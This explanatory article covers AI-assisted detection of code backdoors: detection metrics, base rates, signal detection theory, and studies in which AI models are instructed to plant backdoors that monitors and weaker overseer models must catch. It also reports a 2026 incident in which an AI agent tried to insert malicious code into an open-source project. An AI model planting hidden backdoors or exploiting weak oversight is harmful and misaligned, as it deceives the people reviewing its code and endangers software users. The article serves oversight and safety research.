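# Detecting backdoors in code with AI-assisted oversight

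## What a code backdoor is, and who has to catch it

A code backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put in a program. It lets anyone who knows its trigger cause an effect the program's users never agreed to. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the behaviour, such as a particular username or a particular string in a web request. Otherwise, the program works normally. For decades, the suspects were human programmers and intruders. AI systems now write much of the new code at some companies, so people and weaker AI models increasingly have to check the work of stronger models. A widely quoted estimate from 2025 is that they have a 10% chance of catching a planted backdoor.

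Programmers mostly change existing programs a piece at a time. Each proposed change takes the form of a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Before the change joins the shared code, automated tests usually run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In code review, someone also reads the diff, asks questions about it and approves or rejects it. In an open-source project, where anyone may read the code and offer changes, a maintainer makes the final decision. An overseer is whoever judges whether the code is safe to accept, whether a person, an AI model or a team.

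### Hidden, intended and triggered

Researchers who build detection tools define backdoors in much the same way. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on one such tool, defines a backdoor as a hidden mechanism that developers build and that grants undue privileges to users who know about it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) explicitly includes a secret trigger in its definition. Its example is an official release of vsFTPd, a file-server program. The release contained code that opened a remote command line with full administrator rights to anyone who entered a smiley face as the username. Someone had added the code deliberately, and ordinary use would not reveal it.

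Code is a backdoor only if its behaviour is hidden, depends on a trigger and is intentional. A support login described in the manual is a feature, because nobody has hidden it. A program that misbehaves for every user has no trigger, and its users will probably notice. Behaviour that nobody intended is a bug, however much damage it does.

Vulnerabilities are harder to distinguish from backdoors. A vulnerability is any weakness that an attacker can exploit, whether accidental or deliberate. Most backdoors are therefore vulnerabilities, but an accidental vulnerability is not a backdoor. A deliberate flaw can consist of the same lines of code as an accidental one. The overseer can then distinguish them only by knowing how the lines got there, and may not have that history.

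The word "backdoor" has a second meaning in AI research. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) deals with attackers who tamper with a model's training so that it gives an output of their choosing only when a trigger appears in its input. In one example, a model that checks code for defects classifies defective code as sound whenever the trigger is present. That backdoor is in the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so a reviewer has no source code to read. A code backdoor consists of program instructions, which an overseer can in principle read and run, although the *ROSA* paper notes that proprietary components and device software often arrive only in machine-readable form, without the source.

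### When honest code counts as backdoored

Intention causes the most difficulty in practice of the three conditions, because the code does not record it. *Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring* (Lohrbeer, 2025) includes a small experiment that shows what happens when a definition omits intention.

Refactoring means rewriting code to improve its structure while keeping its behaviour the same. It suits this kind of research because the original program supplies the correct answer for any input. Lohrbeer, who presented the work in a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gave an AI model original programs with their tests and asked for refactored versions. An automated pipeline then checked that the new code had valid syntax, that it passed the original tests, and that the model had actually refactored it, since models sometimes returned the original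 code. In a second pipeline, the model was told to insert a backdoor and prove it with a secret test that gave different results on the old and new code. This difference was the only criterion for a backdoor, and Lohrbeer took it from earlier work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert the people in charge.

A monitor, another AI model, rated how suspicious each program looked. One program from the honest pipeline got a high score, and Lohrbeer also found it suspicious when he read it. So he built another monitor that took honest code and tried to write a secret test against it. He found that 41% of the honest code contained a backdoor, as judged by changed behaviour.

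Lohrbeer concluded that one should not assume an honest model is free of backdoors. For most of these programs, however, accidental changes seem a more likely explanation. A model that rewrites up to 400 lines will sometimes change what happens on an unusual input that the tests do not cover, and the criterion counts each such slip as a backdoor. Nobody had asked for these changes, and possibly nobody knew how to use them. Lohrbeer did find that the backdoors in honest code had a different distribution from the planted ones, though he had not yet sorted either group into types. The figure is also imprecise, because with 60 samples chance alone could shift it by about 12 percentage points either way.

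To fix this, he proposes a definition that requires a vulnerability, not merely a difference in behaviour. This would exclude harmless differences, such as a reworded error message, but it would still leave out intention, because an honest model can open a security hole by accident. That may not matter much to an overseer deciding whether to accept a diff, since an exploitable hole should stay out of the program regardless of who made it or why. Intention matters a good deal for what happens next, because a planted backdoor is a reason to distrust everything else the same author has written, while a bug only needs to be corrected.

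The difference between intention and behaviour also matters when measuring how good an overseer is. In an experiment, the researcher knows the intention from the instruction given to the model, so "clean" means only that nobody told the model to plant anything. If a reviewer flags an honest program whose behaviour really did change, this counts as a mistake when the label is based on the instruction, but as a correct detection when it is based on the behaviour. Lohrbeer's monitor was right about only 47% of the honest code (and 25% of the attacking code), and some of its apparent mistakes on honest code may be errors in the labels. A sound set of test programs needs both a record of what the author set out to do and a check that the supposedly clean programs contain no exploitable change.

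### How three backdoors came to light

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the overseer which code contains a backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues review the best-known backdoors in open-source software and conclude that people found them only through a mix of manual inspection and chance.

In 2011, attackers broke into the server that distributed the program vsFTPd and put up a release containing a backdoor, which stayed there for several days. A reviewer of the project's diffs could not have caught it, because the malicious lines were added to the release package without going through the project's repository.

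In 2021 attackers breached the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites. They added malicious changes directly to the code, which would have let them run their own code on web servers by sending a specially made request. The changes appeared in the project's version history, where ordinary review could find them, and the project caught them before any official release.

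The closest call came in 2024 with XZ Utils, a data-compression package that thousands of other projects depend on, including OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. The backdoor weakened OpenSSH's login check. A performance anomaly in the running software exposed it, so the discovery owed more to luck than to inspection of the code. A backdoor without that side effect would not have given this clue.

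Kokkonis and colleagues have their own tool, which looks for backdoors by running programs, so they have some reason to stress the weakness of current practice. But the three cases probably make that practice look better than it is, because a list of known backdoors includes only those that somebody found, and no one knows how many are missing. The cases show that inspection and luck can work, but not how often.

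### More code for each reviewer

The amount of code that needs inspection is growing fast, most visibly at the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure covers lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic gives a figure of more than 90% for September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The two percentages do not establish a trend, because the later one refers to "contributions", which the filing does not define, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), and it rests on internal records that no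 outside party has verified.

For an overseer, the volume of code matters more than the share. Business Standard also reports from the filing that the average daily amount of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had earlier given a multiple of 8 for the typical engineer in the second quarter, possibly on a different measure, and had warned that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. They probably do, but they are a reasonable measure of how much there is to review, since any line could have something wrong with it.

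Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. By October he no longer considered the percentage worth measuring, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, and Google now tracks productivity and quality. EconoTimes (2026) notes in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* that nobody has a comparable figure for the software industry as a whole. The partial figures are lower. EconoTimes cites a Sonar survey whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, and Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that attributed about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub to AI.

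*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of how this growth affects review. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer. By the end of the period AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes. The number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

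The firm coped mainly by letting software do the reviewing. The share of changes that an automated AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If the threefold growth in volume is measured from the same starting point, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without any comment held steady at around half. A reviewer may have read a change carefully before approving it without comment, but there is no sign of that in the record.

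He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The shares of changes that developers later had to undo or correct stayed flat. They call these coarse measures that miss some defects and incidents, and the measures are even weaker for detecting backdoors. Developers undo a change when something visibly goes wrong, and a backdoor causes no visible fault until someone uses the trigger. We would therefore expect a flat rate of reversals whether the firm had accepted no backdoors or several. The firm is also an unusually eager adopter, with unlimited access to AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains in output as an upper bound.

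Reviewers at Anthropic are under pressure too. The company describes human code review as a new bottleneck in its work, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That result is useful for accidental bugs, but the analysis did not address whether a Claude reviewer would do as well against something another Claude model had hidden on purpose.

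In July 2026, during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with internet access on and some safeguards off, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A student ran the code in isolation and raised the alarm, and the maintainer then refused it (AISI, *Incident Report*; SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*). AISI credits the outcome to human vigilance, not to any technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

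## Detection rates, false alarms and rare backdoors

The student who stopped the attack in July 2026 raised one alarm, and it was right. But when an overseer reads every change at a large company, nearly all of the changes are clean, and each clean change is another chance to raise a false alarm. We therefore need at least two numbers to describe an overseer, how often it flags backdoored code and how often it flags clean code.

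### Four measures

An overseer's verdicts on a set of programs fall into four groups.

| | The program contains a backdoor | The program is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer flags it** | Correct detection | False alarm |
| **The overseer accepts it** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of backdoored programs that the overseer flags, so it depends only on the left column. Other papers call it recall, the hit rate or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean programs that the overseer flags, so it depends only on the right column. Precision is the share of flagged programs that contain a backdoor, so it depends only on the top row. The base rate is the share of all reviewed programs that contain a backdoor. It depends on who writes the code, and the overseer has no influence on it.

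An overseer is only useful if the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, so a high detection rate alone does not show that an overseer is useful. Someone who flags every program without reading any of them has a detection rate of 100%, but the false-alarm rate is also 100%, and precision is no higher than the base rate. Someone who flags programs by tossing a coin gets 50% on both rates.

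Inconsistent names for these measures make results hard to compare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of clean items that a tool flags. Others mean the share of flags that are wrong, and a few papers give a formula for the share of attacks that the tool misses. The first two can differ greatly when backdoors are rare.

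### Ten backdoors in 100,000 changes

Suppose an overseer reviews 100,000 changes, and 10 of them contain a backdoor. (This base rate of 0.01% is invented, since nobody knows the real one.) With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the overseer flags 9 of the 10 backdoors and about 2,000 of the 99,990 clean changes. Only 9 of the roughly 2,009 flagged changes contain a backdoor, so precision is about 0.45%.

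Better detection hardly improves precision, which would rise to just 0.50% if the overseer caught all 10 backdoors. Reducing false alarms helps much more. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% would leave about 200 false flags and raise precision to about 4.3%. For half the flags to be right, the overseer could raise a false alarm on only about one clean change in 11,000.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem. An overseer that never flags anything judges 99.99% of these changes correctly, while the one that catches 9 of the 10 backdoors judges only 98% correctly. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure in security because it gives equal weight to letting a harmless item through and catching an attack.

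Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while forgetting how rarely the thing it tests for occurs. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

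He then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in 10 records each, so 2 records in 100,000 come from an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expects that nobody will then care when the alarm goes off. He concludes that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

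Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, that he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and that his choice of 10 records as a unit was somewhat arbitrary. The choice of unit also matters for code, because an AI reviewer may have to split a large diff into pieces and flag the whole diff if any piece looks malicious. If each clean piece has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a clean diff split into seven pieces has a 13% chance of being flagged.

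His argument also depends on attacks being rare, which may not hold when the suspected attacker is an AI model. A human attacker might slip one bad change in among thousands, but a model that had somehow acquired a tendency to plant backdoors could put them in a large share of the code it writes. At a base rate of 10%, the overseer in the example would have a precision of 83%. It would also flag about 11% of all changes instead of 2%, and that increase would itself be a warning. Low precision is therefore mainly a problem when the author rarely plants backdoors.

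### Answers to the base-rate problem

Two decades after Axelsson's paper, Erbacher found that the problem remained. He calculated that an organisation receiving 2.5 terabytes of network data a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% and analysts who can each check 12 alerts an hour, would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. As he says himself, the exact number means little, but it shows the scale of the problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a real security centre that observed between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Almost half of the alerts were correct matches on activity that turned out to have an ordinary business reason.

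One answer is to check in two stages. Suppose a first overseer that uses little compute has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It passes on about 5,000 clean changes and 9 or 10 backdoored ones from the 100,000, so the base rate at the second stage is nearly 20 times higher. A second overseer with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% then flags 9 backdoored changes and about 50 clean ones, a precision of 15%. This assumes that the two overseers make independent mistakes, which is optimistic, because clean code that looks suspicious to one will often look suspicious to the other. The system also can't catch more backdoors than the first stage does, since nobody looks again at the changes it accepts.

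The monitoring company Datadog uses such a system. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe its first version, a single AI reviewer that reads the company's nearly 10,000 proposed changes a week, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. An early prototype had a false-alarm rate of over 10%, which would mean about 1,000 a week. They report that six months of work on the instructions and the test data brought the rate below 0.03%, or about three a week. They also report a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of clean changes accepted) of more than 93.5%. If this figure and the final false-alarm rate describe the same reviewer on the same data, the detection rate could be as low as 87%. The reviewer did, however, catch every malicious change in a set of known attacks on software packages.

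Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe in *From single pull requests to full software packages* how Datadog later added a second stage. A cheap model screens every change, and a more capable one examines any that the first flags as suspicious. The second model can, for example, look up the author's history or read other files. On 690 test diffs, the number of false alarms fell from 17 to 0. That is a real improvement, but a true rate of around 0.4% could still produce no false alarms on so few diffs, and it would mean 40 a week at Datadog. All these figures come from Datadog, which sells the tool.

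Another way to reduce false alarms is to require proof. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, reports that simply asking an AI model whether a vulnerability is real produces a very high rate of false positives. His system instead plants a secret string somewhere that an attacker should not be able to reach. An AI agent that claims to have found a security hole has to produce the string, and ordinary code checks it. This removes most of the work of sorting true flags from false ones. However, it does not reduce misses, and an agent that correctly suspects a backdoor but cannot find its trigger cannot prove it.

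Good precision in a published result may also be due largely to a high base rate. *MalTotal* (2026), a paper on a tool that searches for malicious code, reports a scan of 120,000 repositories. The tool flagged 1,553 of them, and a manual review found that 502 of the flags (32%) were false positives, a false-alarm rate of only about 0.4%. The remaining flags amount to nearly 1% of all the repositories, about 90 times the base rate in the example above. If only 10 in 100,000 items were malicious, the same false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 2%, even with perfect detection.

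AI models that looked for backdoors without such safeguards still often raised false alarms in early 2026. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave models programs in machine code, some with backdoors and some clean. The models reported nonexistent problems in 28% of the runs on clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001% for practical use, which would mean at most one false alarm in the 100,000 changes.

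### Ability and willingness to flag

An overseer can raise its detection rate by getting better at recognising backdoors or just by flagging more code. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two causes.

The theory represents the overseer's impression of how suspicious each program is as a score. It assumes that backdoored programs score higher on average than clean ones, but that the two groups overlap because some clean code looks odd and some backdoors look innocent. The overseer flags every program whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean programs.

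The measure d' (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. We can calculate it from the two rates:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell-shaped normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell backdoored programs from clean ones.

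An overseer with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d' of 1.366, the difference between z(70%) = 0.524 and z(20%) = −0.842. If someone tells this overseer to be stricter and detection rises to 90%, d' is still 1.366 as long as its ability has not changed. Since z(90%) is 1.282, z(false-alarm rate) must be 1.282 − 1.366 = −0.084, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 47%. The overseer now catches 20 percentage points more of the backdoors but flags more than twice as much clean code, so reporting only the detection rates would make it seem to have improved.

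By the same calculation, the overseer with 90% detection and 2% false alarms has a d' of about 3.3. If it cuts false alarms to 0.2% only by demanding stronger evidence before it flags code, its detection rate falls to about 68%. To keep detection at 90% with 0.2% false alarms, it would have to raise its d' to about 4.2, through better evidence or better judgement.

A second measure, c, describes the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives c as minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, so a positive c means the model leans towards not flagging. In the case above, c moves from 0.16 to −0.60 while d' stays the same. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can be equally good at discriminating and have very different thresholds. They then need different remedies. A model whose threshold is too high may only need new instructions. If d' is low, changing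 the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

An AI overseer's false alarm rate can change greatly while its detection rate stays nearly the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. One model's false alarm rate varied from 58% to 96% depending on what accompanied the recommendation, while the models still caught nearly every planted error. The software company Quesma publishes both rates for this reason. In its *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, one model found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of the clean programs, while another found 46% and raised no false alarms. Most buyers would surely prefer the second model, although it ranks lower on detection alone.

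The formula fails when the false-alarm rate is exactly zero, since z(0%) is minus infinity. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding half a case to each of the four cells of the table before they calculate the rates, so with few clean programs d' depends partly on the correction. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that d' is independent of the threshold only if both groups of scores follow a normal curve with the same spread. Researchers can check this with ratings of suspicion, which let them try many thresholds on the same data, but not with yes-or-no verdicts alone. Some backdoors are much better hidden than others, so equal spread seems doubtful here, and calculated values such as the 47% are best read as approximations.

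### What a flag costs

At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, one person would need about 167 hours to check the 2,009 flags, or more than 18 hours for each backdoor found. Code probably takes longer to check than a network alert. A flag may also hold up the work, and Kokkonis and colleagues count a false alarm as a safe change that their tool wrongly blocked.

Lost trust may do more harm than either. Lamb and colleagues want so few false alarms because they think developers will not put up with noisy alerts, and security engineers will not respond quickly if most alerts turn out to be nothing. Axelsson had no studies of people who respond to intrusion alarms, so he looked at research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. It suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. In our example, more than 99%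 of the overseer's flags are false. People also respond to false alarms by silencing them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes how maintainers write exceptions into detection rules to stop false alarms, and how these exceptions accumulate and stay there. Each exception lowers the detection rate for whatever it covers.

A change is worth flagging when the probability of a backdoor, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the probability that the change is clean, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Erbacher quotes an average cost of $3.92 million for a successful attack. If we assume that checking a flag costs $100, it is worth flagging any change with more than about one chance in 39,000 of containing a backdoor. The average change in the example has one chance in 10,000, so on these figures someone should check all of them. Checking flags would be worthwhile even at a precision of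 0.45%, because it would cost about $200,000 to find nine backdoors that might have cost $35 million.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious commands, recommends accepting more false positives, which analysts can sift, rather than risking a missed attack. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on analysts to recognise a flagged backdoor even after reading many clean changes.

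Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that such studies consistently trace the effect mainly to the threshold. People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, though their ability to recognise it hardly changes. The effect is usually stronger when people learn after each answer whether they were right. Code reviewers get uneven feedback, since they soon hear about a false alarm but may never hear about a missed backdoor. These experiments did not involve reading code, so the size of the effect may well differ, but I see no reason to expect reviewers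 to be immune.

A team should therefore raise only as many flags as its reviewers can check carefully, and He and colleagues found that each reviewer's load had already doubled at the firm they studied. The team does best to focus on changes where a missed backdoor would do the most harm. It can set a low threshold for flagging changes to login checks or to the system that builds and releases the software, and accept many false alarms. It can require much stronger evidence before flagging a low-risk change, such as a new colour for a button.

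## How detection changes when the author is more capable than the overseer

A detection rate depends on both the overseer and the author. A reviewer who catches most of the backdoors that one model plants may catch far fewer of another's, and the worrying case is an author much more capable than the reviewer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how the chance of successful oversight falls as this capability gap grows. The widely quoted 10% estimate comes from their study, which calculated a 10.0% chance that oversight succeeds in a game about backdoored code when the author's rating for general ability is 400 points above the overseer's.

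Many AI companies hope to supervise very capable models by having weaker, trusted systems check stronger ones. The arguments that this would work had mostly been qualitative, and researchers wanted to estimate how often it would fail because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety limits. The United States requires civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 flight hours, and nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

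### The Backdoor Code game

Each of 14 language models played both author and overseer, which the paper calls Houdini and Guard. The games used 225 Python programs for competition-level problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with solutions and tests. The author received a problem and a correct solution, and had to alter the solution so that it would fail on an input the author chose.

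The author won only if the altered program met three conditions. It had to pass the problem's original tests, which the author could not see. Its output had to differ from the original program's on at least one input that the author supplied. The overseer also had to accept the altered program.

The second condition defines a backdoor by changed behaviour alone, the criterion Lohrbeer found too broad. These backdoors only make a program give a wrong answer to a puzzle, and they give nobody access or privileges.

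Even the capable models often failed to produce a working backdoor, so each author had up to five attempts to meet the first two conditions. If all five failed, the author lost the game on that program. If an attempt worked, the overseer received the problem description and the altered program with its comments removed. The overseer then judged five separate times whether the program contained a backdoor, and the majority decided.

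Voting evens out random variation in a model's answers, but it also magnifies whichever way the model leans. If an overseer flags a program in 60% of its single judgements, and the judgements are independent, a majority vote over five judgements will flag the program 68% of the time. If the overseer flags a program in only 40% of single judgements, the vote will flag it 32% of the time.

Unlike an ordinary code reviewer, this overseer did not see the original solution, so it had no diff to read, and it could not run the program. Its job was easier in other ways, because the whole program was in one file, the problem description specified exactly what the program should do, and the overseer knew it was looking for a backdoor.

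### Ratings from wins and losses

Fourteen authors and 14 overseers make 196 pairings. To summarise the results, Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess players know well. An Elo rating is a score fitted to wins and losses, so that the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. If O is the overseer's rating and A is the author's, the formula is:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

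When the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the overseer wins half the time. The overseer wins 76% of the time with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. If the author leads by 400 points, the exponent is 1 and the overseer's chance of winning is 1/11, or 9.1%. The number 400 is a chess convention that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of 10 to 1.

Each model has one rating as an author and another as an overseer, because a model may be better at one role than the other. Engels and colleagues fitted the ratings to the observed win rates and estimated the ratings' uncertainty by repeating the fit on 200 random resamples of the data. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, since adding 100 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

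The fit reduces 196 win rates to 28 ratings, so it loses some detail. If one overseer were especially good at spotting one author's backdoors, its single rating could not show this. The win rates are also uncertain, because with 225 programs, chance alone can shift a win rate near 50% by about 6.5 percentage points either way.

These game ratings measure how well a model plays Backdoor Code. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The 14 models' ratings ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to 1377 for the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used at the time. The capability gap is the difference between the author's and the overseer's general ratings.

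Chatbot Arena is a convenient but rough measure of general ability. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a model can earn a high rating by writing answers that people like, without reasoning any better. This matters for backdoor detection because voters comparing chat answers rarely judge how well a model checks code for hidden faults.

### From general ability to skill at the game

A capability gap of 400 points need not give the author a lead of 400 points in the game. To convert one into the other, Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at any game depends on general ability in a particular way. Below some level g1, a model can't really play, and its game rating stays at a low level E1. Above g1, its game rating rises in a straight line. At a higher level g2, it already plays as well as the game allows, and its rating levels off. Between g1 and g2 the formula for a model with general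 rating g is:

game rating = E1 + m × (g − g1)

The slope m is the number of points of game rating a model gains with each point of general rating. If m is 2, a model that is 100 points better in general is 200 points better at the game. If m is 0, general ability makes no difference.

They first checked this shape on Counting-to-21, a game in which two players count upwards from 1, saying between one and four numbers each turn. Whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by ending successive turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the results had all three parts of the shape. The weakest models often broke the rules, those in the middle improved steadily, and the best ones played perfectly and improved no further.

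That check is encouraging, but Counting-to-21 has a known perfect strategy, unlike hiding or finding backdoors. In the oversight games, the data did not always contain all three parts, so Engels and colleagues compared a straight line with versions that level off at the bottom, the top or both ends. They chose among them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. This method can only detect a plateau if some of the tested AI models have reached it.

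In Backdoor Code, the overseers started with an advantage. Even the strongest authors did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. But performance rose steeply with general ability for authors and barely rose for overseers. Against GPT-4o as the author, overseers of very different general ability won about equally often. Engels and colleagues graph these trends but do not give the values of the slopes.

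The study also covered three other games. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers, who acted as overseers, improved faster. In a debate game and a simulated escape from an AI company, overseers did better as their general ability increased, while the side they were overseeing hardly improved. Backdoor Code was the only one of the four games in which greater general ability favoured the side trying to deceive. A summary of the study, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that a future model could be better at planting backdoors than at finding them, if skill at the game does not level off first.

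### Oversight in several steps

If an overseer is too weak to check a very capable author directly, one option is to put other models in between. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Each check is easier to get right because the capability gap is smaller, but every check has to succeed, so adding steps adds chances to fail.

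Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of the separate steps. If the capability gap between the first overseer and the final author is G, and the final author leads by D points in game rating, a single step succeeds with the chance that the Elo formula gives for a lead of D.

Now divide the gap into n equal steps and assume that both slopes are 1, so that a point of general rating is worth a point of game rating in either role. In the first step, the same overseer faces an author that is only G/n points more capable than itself instead of G. The author's lead falls by the difference, to D − G + G/n. In the next step, overseer and author are both G/n points higher, so the lead is the same again. The chance that all n steps succeed is therefore:

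(1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)))^n

The table gives results for a capability gap of 400, first with no game-specific gap between the first overseer and the final author, then with a game-specific gap of 400.

| Steps | D = 0, each step | D = 0, all steps | D = 400, each step | D = 400, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |

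With D = 0, a second step raises the overall chance from 50% to 57.7%. Each of the two steps is much easier than the single large one, which more than makes up for having two of them. A third step makes each one easier still, but not by enough to make up for the extra step, and the overall chance falls to 55.7%.

With D = 400, extra steps only reduce the overseer's chance of success, because an author and an overseer of equal general ability would be evenly matched in the game. The overseer has at most an even chance in each step, however small, so two steps can't succeed more than a quarter of the time. With D = 0, an overseer would beat an author of equal general ability 91% of the time, so extra steps can help. At this capability gap and with these slopes, a second step is worth adding if D is below about 226 points, where a single step would succeed more than about 21% of the time.

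The slopes are unequal in Backdoor Code, which makes nesting less useful. If the overseers' slope were exactly 0, the model that checks the final author would be no better at the game than the first overseer, however much more capable it was in general. The last step would be as hard as overseeing the author in a single step, and all the earlier steps would also have to succeed, so nesting could never help. The overseers' actual slope was close to 0, so intermediate models would have added little. This agrees with the paper's summary, which reports that the best number of steps grows with the capability gap in every game except Backdoor Code.

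Engels and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they consider only equal steps, and other arrangements might do better. This bound holds only within their model, which multiplies the chances for each step as if the steps were independent. Models trained in similar ways may well share blind spots, in which case one success or failure would make another more likely.

A more basic difficulty is that winning Backdoor Code gives the overseer no reason to trust the stronger model. In nested oversight, a model that passes its check becomes the next trusted overseer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer wins by catching the stronger model with a backdoor, or because that model tried to plant one and failed. Someone would still have to find out why the model misbehaved, correct it and confirm that the correction worked, and the game includes none of this. Multiplying the steps' success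 probabilities therefore gives at most the chance that no deception gets through.

### What the 10.0% assumes

Engels and colleagues obtained the 10.0% detection rate by applying this calculation to the lines they had fitted for Backdoor Code, with the author 400 points more capable than the overseer. They tested no such pair, because the most and least capable of the 14 models were only 274 points apart. The figure therefore depends on the fitted lines staying straight well beyond the tested range.

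The result also depends on the starting overseer. If the authors' and overseers' slopes were equal, the same capability gap would give the author the same lead anywhere on the scale. Because the line is steep for authors and nearly flat for overseers, the lead depends on the author's capability and hardly at all on the overseer's. The paper does not give the starting overseer's general rating.

This omission can make a large difference. Suppose all overseers are equally good at the game, an author rated 1377 is evenly matched with them, and the authors' slope is 1. An author 400 points above the weakest tested model would have a general rating of 1503 and lead by 126 points in the game, and the overseer would succeed 33% of the time. An author 400 points above the strongest tested model would have a general rating of 1777 and lead by 400 points, and the overseer would succeed 9% of the time,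 although the capability gap is the same. Anyone applying the 10.0% to a particular pair of models would need to know where on the scale that figure belongs.

### Wins without detection

The overseer's win rate is higher than its detection rate, because it also wins whenever the author fails to produce a working backdoor. If w is the share of programs for which the author produces one, and d is the detection rate on those programs, then:

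overseer's win rate = 1 − w × (1 − d)

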